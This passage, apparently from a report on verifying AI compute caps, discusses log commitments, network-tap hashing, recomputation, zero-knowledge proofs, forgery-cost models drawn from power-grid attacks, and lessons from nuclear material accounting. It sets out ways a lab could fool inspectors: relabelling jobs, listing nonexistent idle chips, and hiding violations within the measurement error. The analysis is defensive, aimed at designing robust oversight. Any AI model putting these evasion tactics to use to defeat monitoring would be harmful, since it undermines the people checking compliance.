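Making these deposits gives the lab less time to decide which records to falsify. Suppose an agreement caps automated research at 400,000 GPU-hours a month, and the imaginary lab reaches the cap on March 20. Without deposits, it could wait until April, see how far over it was, and relabel enough jobs to bring the recorded total back under the cap. With daily deposits, the records for the first 20 days are already fixed. The lab could still mislabel jobs it runs from March 21 onward, but it would have to write each false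 label the same evening, before it knew what other evidence the inspector would obtain.

Honest labs also make mistakes in their records, so they need a way to correct them. They can add a new entry that refers to the old one and leave both in place. Inspectors could then see a burst of corrections made just before an inspection.

However, hashes don't expose a label that was false from the start or a job that nobody logged. To catch either, the inspector needs evidence that the lab didn't write.

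### Hashing the traffic instead of the log

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper for MIRI, proposes hashing the traffic on the data center's network cables. The paper assumes an agreement between rival states, each of which wants to check the other without giving away its own secrets. The design works in five steps:

1. Inspectors seal off a group of machines so that it can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables. For inference, the group could be as small as a few hundred accelerators.
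2. A simple device on the cable, a network tap, copies the traffic, hashes it in small pieces without interpreting it, and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The lab receives the same hashes and recalculates them, to make sure that the tap isn't sending out anything else.
3. The lab keeps the traffic itself and writes a manifest, which lists what each stretch of hashes contains, such as one reply to a customer.
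4. At any later time, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random.
5. The lab enters the matching traffic into a sealed computing environment in its own building, where computers check it against the hashes and rerun the computation.

The manifest is still an editable record, but the inspectors' tap has already hashed the traffic, so each false line in the manifest has to fit that traffic.

The sealed environment has no connection to ordinary networks. It contains at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by the lab, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. All of them receive the same material and check it independently, and a result leaves the environment only if they agree. By default the result is minimal, such as a list of the hashes that passed.

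Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which both sides may distrust. Cankaya therefore proposes that a small trusted computer give the chips the inputs but withhold the lab's claimed output, so that a compromised chip has no access to the answer it would have to fake.

A check can fail in three ways. If the lab can't produce the traffic, or produces traffic that doesn't match the hash, it fails the challenge outright. If the rerun gives a different output, the cause may be a false manifest or a technical fault, so someone has to investigate. If the three systems' results differ, the systems release nothing, and someone has to find out why.

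Recomputing records would be especially useful for enforcing a waiting period on new models. Suppose the lab may use only models at least 90 days old for research, and the manifest attributes a piece of code to an old model when a new one wrote it. Rerunning the old model would produce different code, which would give the inspector evidence that the recorded model is wrong.

Reruns can also help an inspector check the logged hours. A rerun shows how much arithmetic a job needed, and the inspector can compare this with the time the chips were supposedly busy. If the log assigns 100,000 GPU-hours to a batch of replies that should have taken about 60,000, either the lab's software is inefficient or the chips were doing something else as well.

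### Getting the same answer twice

Recomputation is difficult because two runs of the same model on the same input can give slightly different results, even if nobody has tampered with either. Chips round their intermediate results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. But if the chip adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A model does billions of such additions for every token, and the small differences can eventually change a word in the output.

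An honest lab will fail the check unless the inspector tolerates such differences, but tolerating them gives a lab some room to hide information in its traffic.

Cankaya argues that exact reruns are possible if the lab records the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chips processed together. Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment during inference, and it can be recorded as a single whole number. The rerun can use different hardware, because software can imitate the original order of additions. Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small model, using a proof-of-concept emulator not yet optimized for speed.

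### How many reruns are enough

An inspector can't rerun everything, so the result depends on sampling. If a share p of the entries is false, a randomly chosen entry is true with probability 1 − p. The probability that n independent choices are all true is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so

detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

Cankaya gives these results:

| Entries checked | Chance of finding a 1% rate of false entries | Chance of finding a 0.1% rate |
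|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The total number of entries doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 checks reveal as much about 50 million entries as about 50,000. This is why Cankaya thinks a few hundred to a few thousand checks per audit are enough to be useful.

An audit that finds no violations can still miss some. If a lab sends 50 million replies a month and an inspector checks 300 of them without finding a false one, the inspector can be about 95% confident that fewer than 500,000 of the month's replies were false.

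Choosing entries with equal probability also works badly when a violation consists of a few large jobs. If ten forbidden jobs sit among a million log entries, 3,000 checks have about a 3% chance of including one. Favoring larger jobs, as VCAD does with projects, would fix this. If the inspector chose entries in proportion to their logged GPU-hours and those ten jobs used 2% of the hours, 150 checks would have about a 95% chance of including one.

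The formula assumes that every check of a false entry exposes it. If a check exposes a false entry only half the time, 300 checks have about a 78% chance of exposing at least one false entry when 1% of entries are false, and the inspector needs about 600 checks to get back to 95%. Recomputation alone can't expose some false entries, however many checks the inspector runs. For example, it can't expose a false purpose label, because a rerun gives the same output whether the lab labeled the job "research" or "customer service".

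An honest lab can also fail a check. If one honest rerun in 1,000 fails because of a hardware fault or a software bug, the lab has a 95% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 checks. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system for typical false alarms and agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch, but the design leaves the details of that procedure open.

### Forged training records

Training is harder to check by recomputation than inference. An inspector can rerun one reply with just the model and the customer's request, but rerunning part of a training run requires the model's exact state at the start of that part, all the data it trained on next, and enough chips to repeat the work. If a lab trains on 10,000 GPUs and saves the model once an hour, repeating one interval takes 10,000 GPU-hours. Saving more often reduces the computation needed for each check but takes more storage,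 since the weights alone of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes.

In 2021 Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed a scheme of this kind in *Proof-of-Learning*. The model's owner saves the weights at intervals during training and records which data was used between saves. A verifier loads one saved version, repeats the recorded steps, and checks whether the result is close to the next saved version. The match need not be exact, because training on different hardware doesn't give exactly the same weights. To save computation, the verifier repeats only some of the intervals, chiefly those in which the weights changed most. *Proof-of-Learning* argued that forging such a record would take at least as much computation as the training itself.

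Zhang, Liu and colleagues soon refuted that claim in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022), showing that they could produce a record that passed verification with significantly less work than honest training. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Fang and colleagues, including Jia, the lead author of the original scheme, found forgeries that took even less work and succeeded under different verification settings. The 2023 paper concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how training works.

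The scheme was mainly meant to establish who had trained a model. An inspector enforcing a cap would worry instead that a lab had spent GPU-hours on forbidden research and would claim they went to permitted work. The lab could support that claim with a forged training record, and the later papers suggest that forging one could take far fewer GPU-hours than the record would account for.

Daily deposits would probably have made those forgeries harder. A forger who already has the finished model can prepare the whole record afterward, but a lab that deposits a hash of each saved version during training has to commit to the early versions before the final one exists. The deposits wouldn't help if the lab had trained the model earlier or elsewhere. Exact recomputation would help more because it would remove the allowance for small differences, but Cankaya's demonstration covered inference, not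 training.

### Proofs in place of reruns

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic alternative to the sealed environment. It lets a lab convince anyone that a particular computation gave a particular result, without revealing private inputs such as the model's weights and without the checker having to repeat the computation. Cankaya treats such proofs as a second option, to adopt if they become practical.

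They have recently become much cheaper. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, an open-source prototype that proves which model produced a given reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could contribute to verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements. The researchers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the main figures:

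| Step | Cost in the tests |
|---|---|
| Preparing the model | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking one proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |
| GPU time compared with ordinary processing | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

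The ratio in the last row is relative to the time an ordinary system needs to read a prompt. Writing a reply usually takes longer per token, so the ratio for a whole conversation would probably be lower.

At 110 tokens a second, a proof for a 1,024-token request takes about nine seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Anthropic's technical report as summarized in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). *Sable* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that FlashProve takes 0.56 trillionths of a second per active parameter per token, compared with 30.2 for the older system zkLLM. Part of the difference comes from faster hardware.

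An overhead of 72 times would be prohibitive if a lab had to prove every reply, but much less of a problem if it proved only a random sample. On one H100, FlashProve could prove 300 requests of 1,024 tokens in about 47 minutes, and 3,000 in under eight hours. A lab that proved one request in 10,000 would add less than 1% to its computation for reading prompts. Cankaya estimated that with zkLLM, which is slower, 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 serving a small model could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of those passed, the inspector could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules.

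These estimates assume that the proofs cover the model as the lab runs it, and FlashProve's don't yet. According to Infobae, it handles only requests of up to 1,024 tokens and only mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. It also proves a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers and always picks the highest-scoring token, while ordinary systems use floating-point numbers and usually choose tokens with some randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of the 192 ordinary replies researchers checked matched the whole-number version's top choice at every position. An honest lab could therefore have trouble proving the replies it sent.

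The software is also open to some doubt, because the team doesn't promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code match, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic would be among the companies that an inspector had to check, so it helps that the code is public for outsiders to examine.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tries to close the gap by proving random samples of the original floating-point computation, to within the chips' expected rounding error. The method is far from ready for large models. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time. At the default settings, the checker would also accept a reply if slightly less than half of the computation behind it was wrong. Lowering that limit to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315.

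That is many more samples than the formula above suggests, because the provider's proof determines which parts the checker looks at. A cheating provider could prepare one proof after another until the samples missed the false parts, so Song has to make each attempt extremely unlikely to succeed. If an outsider supplies the random choice, 153 samples are enough, though that figure also allows a higher chance of error. Inspectors who rerun jobs have the same reason to choose the sample themselves, after the lab has committed to its records.

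Even a perfect proof of this kind wouldn't show how much computation a lab had used in total. Song states that the proof shows the provider has a valid record of the computation, but not which GPU ran it. To check compliance with a cap on research, an inspector would need a proof of total use. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, two research groups there discussed extending zero-knowledge proofs to properties such as the amount of computation used in training.

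### What nobody has built yet

Nobody has built Cankaya's complete system. The paper is a working draft, and Cankaya invites readers to find mistakes in it. Some parts have commercial precedents. For example, Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, uses 60 network devices to capture and timestamp its trading traffic. Other parts, such as the filter that removes messages hidden in the timing or headers of network packets, exist only as prototypes. The separate computers that check each other's hashes still need engineering tests and trial attacks by experts.

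The cost is also uncertain. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the equipment only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The estimate for the taps assumes that the cables carry at most about 100 times as much data as customer requests and replies alone, but nobody has yet established what makes up the traffic in and out of an AI data center.

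Checking training takes more equipment as well as more recomputation. A training run may use a whole cluster, so inspectors would have to seal off a much larger group of machines or tap the very fast links inside the cluster. Amodo, the hardware firm working on the pilot, is still studying whether simple optical splitters work at those speeds.

The seal around the machines won't be perfect either, because radio signals or power lines could carry data past the tap. Cankaya considers keeping such leaks below kilobits per second much more realistic than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, about 11 megabytes could leak in a day. Two terabytes of model weights would take about 500 years to leak, but a written summary of an experiment would take minutes.

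The taps also cover only the machines connected to them. Chips in an undeclared building would produce no hashes for the inspector to challenge, and every rerun of the declared work could still succeed.

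## How forgery cost grows with the number and kind of sources

A lab that has broken a limit on research can usually choose among several false stories about the same month, such as logging the forbidden hours as idle or as customer service, and each story contradicts different true records. The forgery cost is the cost of the cheapest set of changes that leaves every one of the inspector's comparisons satisfied:

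forgery cost = min<sub>s</sub> Σ<sub>k ∈ K(s)</sub> c<sub>k</sub>

For a false story s, K(s) is the set of sources that contradict it, and c<sub>k</sub> is the cost of falsifying source k. That cost may include money, time, computation, accomplices and the risk of exposure. These have no common unit, so the simplest approach is to count the sources a forger would have to falsify.

An inspector can raise the forgery cost by adding a source that contradicts a story or by making an existing source harder to falsify. But the formula takes the minimum over all stories, so the forgery cost is zero if even one story has no source contradicting it.

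### What one more record adds

An additional record barely raises the cost of forgery if software generates it from a database the lab already controls. Dán and Sandberg's *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems* uses this idea in a model of attacks on power grids. The model groups the grid's meters into blocks, and the attacker's cost is for getting into a block, after which they can change any number of its readings. A block might be all the meters that report through one unit at a substation, and the equivalent in a lab might be everything that one administrator can edit.

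Each record from a separate source adds a roughly fixed amount to the cost of forgery, so ten such sources cost about ten times as much to falsify as one. To make outside records match a false log, for instance, the lab would need someone at the utility to change its bill and another accomplice at a cloud company to change its invoice.

The cost of forgery rises faster when changing one record requires changing others. Suppose a lab overstates how much computation it sold to customers. The total is a single number, but it has to equal the sum of the customers' bills. If 40 large customers keep their own copies of their bills, some of those copies must be falsified too, and each false bill has to match the customer's payment and the bank's record of it.

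| How the cost rises | What puts a source in this class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Barely | The forger already controls the data it comes from | A dashboard that reads the job log |
| By a fixed amount | Someone else keeps it, and few other records depend on it | The utility's copy of the power bill |
| Faster | Changing it contradicts further records, which other people keep | Sales broken down by customer |

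A record's class depends on who is forging it as well as on the record itself. The utility and the cloud company are two sources if a lab cheats alone, but closer to one if the lab has help from a government that can give orders to both.

### False readings that fit the physics

Researchers who study power-grid security have worked out much of the mathematics of consistent forgery, because the readings from a grid must satisfy physical equations. A control center uses meters that measure power flows to calculate the grid's state, which includes the relative timing of the alternating voltage at each junction, or bus. There are more meters than unknowns, so the center can also check whether the readings agree.

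In a simplified linear model, the readings are

z = Hx + e

where z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n unknowns and e is the measurement error. The matrix H follows from the layout of the grid and the properties of its lines. The control center finds the state x̂ that fits the readings best, then calculates how far the readings are from what that state would produce. If the mismatch ‖z − Hx̂‖ exceeds a threshold, an alarm goes off.

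Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that this check can fail completely against a deliberate forgery. If an attacker adds false amounts a to the readings, and a = Hc for some list of numbers c, then

z + a = H(x + c) + e.

The forged readings are the ones that untampered meters would have given if the grid had been in the state x + c. The control center calculates the wrong state, but the mismatch is no larger than before, so no new alarm goes off.

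For example, suppose 100 megawatts flow into a junction and leave on two lines that carry 60 and 40. If someone changes only the 60 reading to 50, the readings no longer balance. If they also change the 100 to 90, the readings balance again, because 90 megawatts could have divided into 50 and 40.

In Liu and colleagues' simulations of a standard test system with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needed to falsify only 10 readings to give one chosen unknown a specific false value, though they had to be the right 10. The longer journal version, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), proves that an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find some undetectable forgery, whichever meters they are. In the 300-bus system, which has 299 unknowns, that means more than 823 meters. The number of meters alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard forgery is.

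### How many readings must be false

Researchers later gave each reading a security index, the smallest number of readings an attacker must falsify to change that one undetected. Hendrickx, Johansson and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient Computations of a Security Index for False Data Attacks*, give an example with five readings that depend on three unknowns, here called a, b and c:

| Reading | What it measures | Security index | A smallest set that must be false |
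|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −a − b | 2 | 1 and 5 |
| 2 | −a | 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 3 | a | 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 4 | a − c | 1 | 4 alone |
| 5 | −b | 2 | 1 and 5 |

Only reading 4 depends on c, so a false value there implies a different c, which no other reading contradicts. Engineers call such a reading a critical measurement. To change reading 3, an attacker has to claim a false value of a, which also affects reading 2 and at least one other. A common redundancy test flags reading 4 but, as Hendrickx and colleagues point out, doesn't make it obvious that readings 1 and 5 are also fairly weak.

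The index is hard to calculate for a large grid, although Hendrickx and colleagues found an efficient method for grids where every line and every bus has a meter. An inspector's problem would be much smaller, since a computer could check all of the roughly one million combinations of twenty sources.

Counting readings treats them as equally hard to falsify. *Cyber Risk Analysis of Combined Data Attacks Against Power System State Estimation* (2017) therefore extends the index to include the resources each attack requires. An inspector should do the same, since a lab may be able to falsify a purpose label in a minute but may have to bribe someone to falsify a utility's record.

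### Protecting a few well-chosen readings

The defender can use the same mathematics to block these forgeries. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* showed that protecting a set of basic measurements, just enough readings to calculate every unknown, is both necessary and sufficient. In the 300-bus system, that would be 299 well-chosen meters out of 1,122. The attacker can still alter the other 823, but any change will contradict the state calculated from the protected readings.

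In *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks*, Bi and Zhang (2013) proved a version for a defender who cares about only some of the unknowns. Protecting a set of readings secures an unknown if and only if the defender could calculate that unknown from the protected readings alone.

In the five-reading example, protecting readings 3, 4 and 5 secures everything, because they determine a, b and c. But protecting readings 1, 2, 3 and 5 leaves c open to forgery, because none of them depends on it. Protecting four readings can therefore secure less than protecting three. Bi and Zhang warn that installing protection in a random order can leave many unknowns exposed for a long time. Inspectors who could install only a few instruments a month would have the same problem.

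*Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) states that the cost of fully protecting a grid with several thousand buses would probably exceed any practical security budget. Protecting whole blocks can be cheaper than protecting single meters. Dán and Sandberg found that in sparse networks, where each bus connects to only a few others, the number of blocks to protect can be far smaller than the number of unknowns.

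These guarantees hold for the linear model, which becomes less accurate in large grids. They also assume that the defender doesn't discard honest readings. When readings disagree, a control center normally removes the ones that fit worst, and *Data Framing Attack on State Estimation* (2013) showed that an attacker who gets honest meters blamed for the mismatch needs to control only about half as many meters as the security index suggests. An inspector who finds one record that disagrees with five others should therefore measure the quantity again before concluding that that record is faulty.

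Liu and colleagues stress that a grid attacker has to know the grid's current layout, which changes often and which normally only the control center has. A lab does not face this obstacle because it already knows the layout of its own data center, probably better than the inspector does.

### A lab with 1,000 accelerators

The grid results can be applied to a small invented lab with 1,000 accelerators. In a 30-day month of 720 hours it has 720,000 GPU-hours. It really spends 300,000 on research and 300,000 on serving customers, and the other 120,000 are idle. Each accelerator draws 1.8 kilowatts when active and 0.6 when idle, including its share of everything else in the building. The month's energy use is therefore

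600,000 × 1.8 + 120,000 × 0.6 = 1,152,000 kilowatt-hours,

or 1,152 megawatt-hours (MWh).

An agreement caps research at 100,000 GPU-hours, but the lab used 300,000. If it logs the extra 200,000 as idle, the log will show 400,000 active hours and 320,000 idle ones, which should have used 912 MWh. The meter will show 240 MWh more, leaving 21% of the measured energy unaccounted for.

If the lab logs the same research hours as customer serving, the log still shows the correct 600,000 active hours, which imply 1,152 MWh. The log agrees with the chip count, power meter and heat measurements. In the notation of the grid papers, this lie is a c for which Hc = 0. The lab doesn't have to falsify any physical reading, because none of them depends on whether the chips were doing research or serving customers.

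Suppose the network company that carries the lab's customer traffic counts 600 billion tokens in the replies. If a GPU-hour of serving produces 2 million tokens on average, those replies took 300,000 GPU-hours. The false log lists 500,000, which should have produced 1 trillion tokens, so the company's count would reveal the forgery. It would not reveal a forgery in which the lab reports its serving hours correctly and falsely records other hours as idle.

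The table compares these stories with two that involve a false number of chips:

| Story about the 200,000 hours | Chips | Energy | Tokens | Source that contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1,000 | 1,152 MWh | 600 billion | None |
| They were idle | 1,000 | 912 MWh | 600 billion | Power meter |
| They served customers | 1,000 | 1,152 MWh | 1 trillion | Traffic count |
| They never existed, and neither did the chips that ran them | 722 | 792 MWh | 600 billion | Chip count and power meter |
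| They were idle, and so were 556 extra chips | 1,556 | 1,152 MWh | 600 billion | Chip count |

In the last story, the lab lists nonexistent chips as idle. An idle chip draws a third as much power as an active one, so enough nonexistent chips would account for all the energy that the hidden research used. An inspector looking only for missing chips would not notice the extra ones in the inventory. Trying to find and test a sample of the listed chips would expose the story.

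With all three sources, the inspector can calculate the research hours without consulting the log. If r, s and i are the hours of research, serving and idle time, then

r + s + i = 720,000 (chip count)

1.8(r + s) + 0.6i = 1,152,000 (power meter)

s = 300,000 (traffic count)

The first two equations give 120,000 idle hours and 600,000 active ones. Subtracting the serving hours from the active hours leaves 300,000 for research. Without the traffic count, research could take any value from zero to 600,000 hours. This is a small example of Bi and Zhang's condition. Only the research figure matters under the cap, but the inspector must protect all three readings to secure it.

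With three readings for three unknowns, no reading is redundant. Each is a critical measurement, so a forger who controlled any one of them could make a false story fit. If the inspector counted the chips and owned the power meter but the lab supplied the token count, the lab would need to falsify only that count. Additional sources would make forgery harder. If heat were measured as well as power, the lab would need to falsify two records to support the idle story. It would also need to falsify two to support the serving story if customers' payments were checked as well as the traffic count.

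Like a power estimate, the traffic count depends on an efficiency figure. The lab could claim that its serving was inefficient, producing 1.2 million tokens an hour instead of 2 million, so 600 billion tokens would have taken 500,000 hours. The inspector could test that claim by rerunning a sample of requests on the same kind of chip. The count also wouldn't separate customers' requests from the lab's own, so payments would be useful evidence of who made them.

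A real lab does more than three kinds of work. If it also trained permitted models, the subtraction would give the combined hours of research and training, and the inspector would need a fourth source to separate them. The equations would also hold only approximately, so a lab could try to hide a violation small enough to fall within the margin of error.

### A forger who wants to avoid being caught

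So far, we have measured forgery cost by counting false records, but the risk of getting caught may matter more to a lab. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) introduced a model of a "covert adversary", which is willing to cheat, but only if it probably won't be caught. The model is for cryptography in which parties who distrust each other calculate something together without revealing their private data. Cryptographers had mostly assumed that adversaries were either semi-honest, following the rules but trying to learn more than they should, or malicious, and so might do anything. Aumann and Lindell think the covert model describes many companies, politicians and diplomats, who can't risk the embarrassment of exposure.

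The cryptographic definition of covert security includes a deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. Any attempt to cheat must be detected with probability at least ε, so at ε = 0.5 a cheater may still succeed half the time.

Accepting a lower ε reduces the computation needed for protection. In one protocol, one party prepares several encrypted copies of a calculation, and the other opens all but one to check them. Three copies, together with a second safeguard repeated three times for each bit of input, give an ε of one half. Ten copies and ten repetitions give about nine-tenths. An inspector who reruns a random sample of jobs faces a similar tradeoff, because a larger sample raises the chance of detection but takes more computation.

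Cankaya applies this model to AI agreements. Cheating doesn't pay if the probability of detection multiplied by the cost of getting caught exceeds the expected gain. Suppose hidden research would be worth $100 million to a lab, and exposure would cost it $150 million. If the lab keeps the benefit even when caught, the inspector needs a detection probability above 67% to deter it. If the lab loses the benefit when caught, the detection probability p only has to satisfy 150p > 100(1 − p), so anything above 40% is enough.

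Aumann and Lindell make the same distinction. Under their strongest definition, a cheater who gets caught gains nothing. They compare the weaker alternative to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. Research is closer to the weaker case, because an inspector might force a lab to delete a model, but the lab's researchers would still remember which experiments had worked.

Cankaya warns that deterrence also weakens when a cheater can pass off a mismatch as a malfunction. If inspectors notice 80% of forgeries but the lab can plausibly blame half of those mismatches on faulty equipment, only 40% of forgeries lead to a penalty. Treating every mismatch as cheating would be no better, because false accusations over ordinary faults would soon wreck the agreement.

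A lab can also rehearse a forgery. Cankaya points out that attackers can test their methods in secret on copies of the verification equipment, then use only the methods that work reliably. This is easier with records, since a lab can run the inspector's comparisons on its false set before handing it over. It can't do this for records it hasn't seen, such as a customer's copy of a bill, or for a random sample the inspector hasn't yet chosen. These checks keep the risk of detection high even if the lab knows exactly how the inspection works.

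### When detection probabilities can be multiplied

It is tempting to calculate the total risk by multiplication. If three checks each have a 50% chance of exposing a forgery, the chance that all three miss it seems to be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%, which gives an 88% chance of detection. The correct formula is

P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed).

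The simple multiplication works only if the checks are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the others no more likely. That is often false for records. Suppose one building management system stores all the readings that the checks rely on, and there is a 40% chance that the forger controls it. If so, every check misses. Otherwise, each check independently has a five in six chance of exposing the forgery. Each one still works 50% of the time overall, but adding more of them soon stops helping:

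| Number of checks | Chance of detection if independent | Chance of detection with the shared system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 3 | 88% | 60% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 60% |

No number of extra checks on that system can raise the chance above 60%. One check on a system the forger doesn't control would help more. Similarly, Cankaya argues that when computers check each other's results in the proposed sealed environment, their agreement is good evidence only if they don't share vulnerabilities. They therefore need separately sourced components and as little common code as possible.

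Multiplying the chances of a miss also gives the wrong answer when the checks test different stories. Suppose the power meter has a 90% chance of exposing the idle story at the example lab, and the traffic count has a 90% chance of exposing the serving story. If the lab tells the idle story, it has to get past only the power meter, and if it tells the serving story, it has to get past only the traffic count. Either forgery therefore has a 10% chance of escaping, not the 1% an inspector would get by multiplying the two chances of a miss.

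Random sampling comes closer to independence if the inspector makes the random choice, though every check in the sample may still share a weakness.

### Choosing the next source

An inspector with a limited budget has to decide which source to add next. Dán and Sandberg consider a grid operator in a similar position, who can try to raise either the minimum cost of an attack or the average cost of the attacks that remain possible.

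At the example lab, the two goals lead to different choices. Suppose the inspector has counted and tested the chips personally, which leaves the idle and serving stories. The table gives the number of records that would have to be false for each, assuming that different people control all the sources:

| Sources besides the chip count | Idle story | Serving story | Cheapest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
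| Power meter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Power meter and four other energy measurements | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Power meter and traffic count | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Power meter, heat meter, traffic count and customer payments | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Adding a single traffic count to the power meter is more useful than adding four more energy measurements, because the traffic count rules out the serving story, which is consistent with all five energy measurements. Those five measurements are the best choice by the average, but the average doesn't account for a forger's ability to choose which story to tell.

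The choice also depends on listing the right stories. If the inspector had trusted the inventory without checking it, the 556 nonexistent chips would have been an easy way to get around both the power meter and the traffic count. Before buying another instrument, an inspector should look for the story that is easiest to fake and fits all the evidence so far, then ask what evidence would contradict it. If that story differs from the truth only in what the computation was for, the evidence may have to come from outside the data center.

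## Hiding a violation inside measurement error

A lab may not have to forge anything if its violation is small enough to fit inside the inspector's error band.

The small lab with 1,000 accelerators used 1,152 MWh in a month. Suppose inspectors accept a difference of up to 5%, or about 58 MWh, between the metered energy and the energy implied by the job log. An active accelerator at that lab draws 1.2 kilowatts more than an idle one, so the lab could run 48,000 GPU-hours of unlogged research within this margin. The log would omit those hours, but its entries and the utility's bill would all be accurate. If research were capped at 100,000 GPU-hours, the lab could exceed the cap by almost half.

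Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem since the 1970s, and most of the theory comes from them.

### Why plutonium never quite adds up

Material unaccounted for (MUF), the gap between the book inventory and the physical one, should be zero for countable items such as chips. But a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel to extract the plutonium, has to measure liquids in tanks, so its MUF is almost never exactly zero. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Neu (1980) remark in *Verification of Nuclear Material Balances* that "book-physical inventory difference" would be a better name, because usually nothing is missing and the measurements are slightly off.

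They distinguish two kinds of error. Random errors differ from one measurement to the next, so they partly cancel. A calibration error comes from the instrument and shifts all its measurements in the same direction, so it accumulates. If a plant measures N batches of the same kind, the variance of the total (the square of its standard error) is

variance = N·σ<sub>r</sub><sup>2</sup> + N<sup>2</sup>·σ<sub>s</sub><sup>2</sup>

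where σ<sub>r</sub> is the typical random error in one measurement and σ<sub>s</sub> is the typical calibration error. Suppose each batch contains 10 kg of plutonium, with a random error of 0.1 kg and a calibration error of 0.05 kg:

| Batches | Plutonium measured | Random error in the total | Calibration error in the total | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 kg | 0.1 kg | 0.05 kg | 0.11 kg |
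| 100 | 1,000 kg | 1 kg | 5 kg | 5.1 kg |
| 800 | 8,000 kg | 2.8 kg | 40 kg | 40.1 kg |

The calibration error is the smaller of the two errors for a single batch, but it makes up nearly all the uncertainty for 800 batches. This is why a plant's uncertainty grows roughly in proportion to the amount of material it handles.

Calibration errors can have ordinary causes. At Rokkasho, a large reprocessing plant in northern Japan, the first precise measurement is made in a tank, where the amount of liquid is calculated from its pressure. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, report that air bubbles collected under protective sheaths and distorted the pressure readings. The operator had to cut the sheaths away, at great cost. Engineers found the flaw while testing the plant. If they had missed it, it could have affected the measurement of every batch.

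### How much a plant could lose

An inspector has to decide how much material unaccounted for (MUF) should trigger an alarm. If the measurement errors follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 1.645 standard errors gives an honest plant a 5% chance of a false alarm. A real loss then has to reach 3.29 standard errors before the inspector has a 95% chance of detecting it.

Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, cites an estimate by Marvin Miller of MIT for the Rokkasho reprocessing plant. With a measurement uncertainty of 1% and one inventory a year, the plant would have to lose 246 kg of plutonium for inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting the loss, if they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. This implies a standard error of about 75 kg. The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount that might be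 enough to make a nuclear explosive, is 8 kg. A loss of 8 kg would trigger an alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if nothing was missing.

Miller's estimate dates from 1990, but the IAEA still expected a 1% uncertainty at reprocessing plants in 2001. The throughput he assumed may be slightly high. SRS Watch (2023), an advocacy group, reports that Japan's power companies expect the plant to separate 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year at full capacity. At that rate, the smallest detectable loss would fall to about 217 kg, still 27 significant quantities.

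Real plants have accumulated gaps of this size. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, plutonium powder stuck to the equipment, and by 1994 MUF had reached about 69 kg. The operator could measure the stuck powder in place only to within about 15%, or 10 kg, so the IAEA couldn't exclude the loss of a significant quantity. According to Lyman, the operator spent $100 million to remove and clean the old equipment and install replacements, and by late 1996 it had reduced MUF to less than 10 kg.

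A leak at Thorp, a reprocessing plant at the British nuclear site Sellafield, shows how long a real loss can go unnoticed. Liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium escaped from a pipe over nine months. The staff responsible for the accounts were the first to notice a problem, but only after eight months. A few months before the public learned of the leak, an audit found nearly 30 kg of plutonium unaccounted for at Sellafield. The Los Angeles Times' *Plant Can’t Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium* reports that the UK Atomic Energy Authority called that figure "within international standards".

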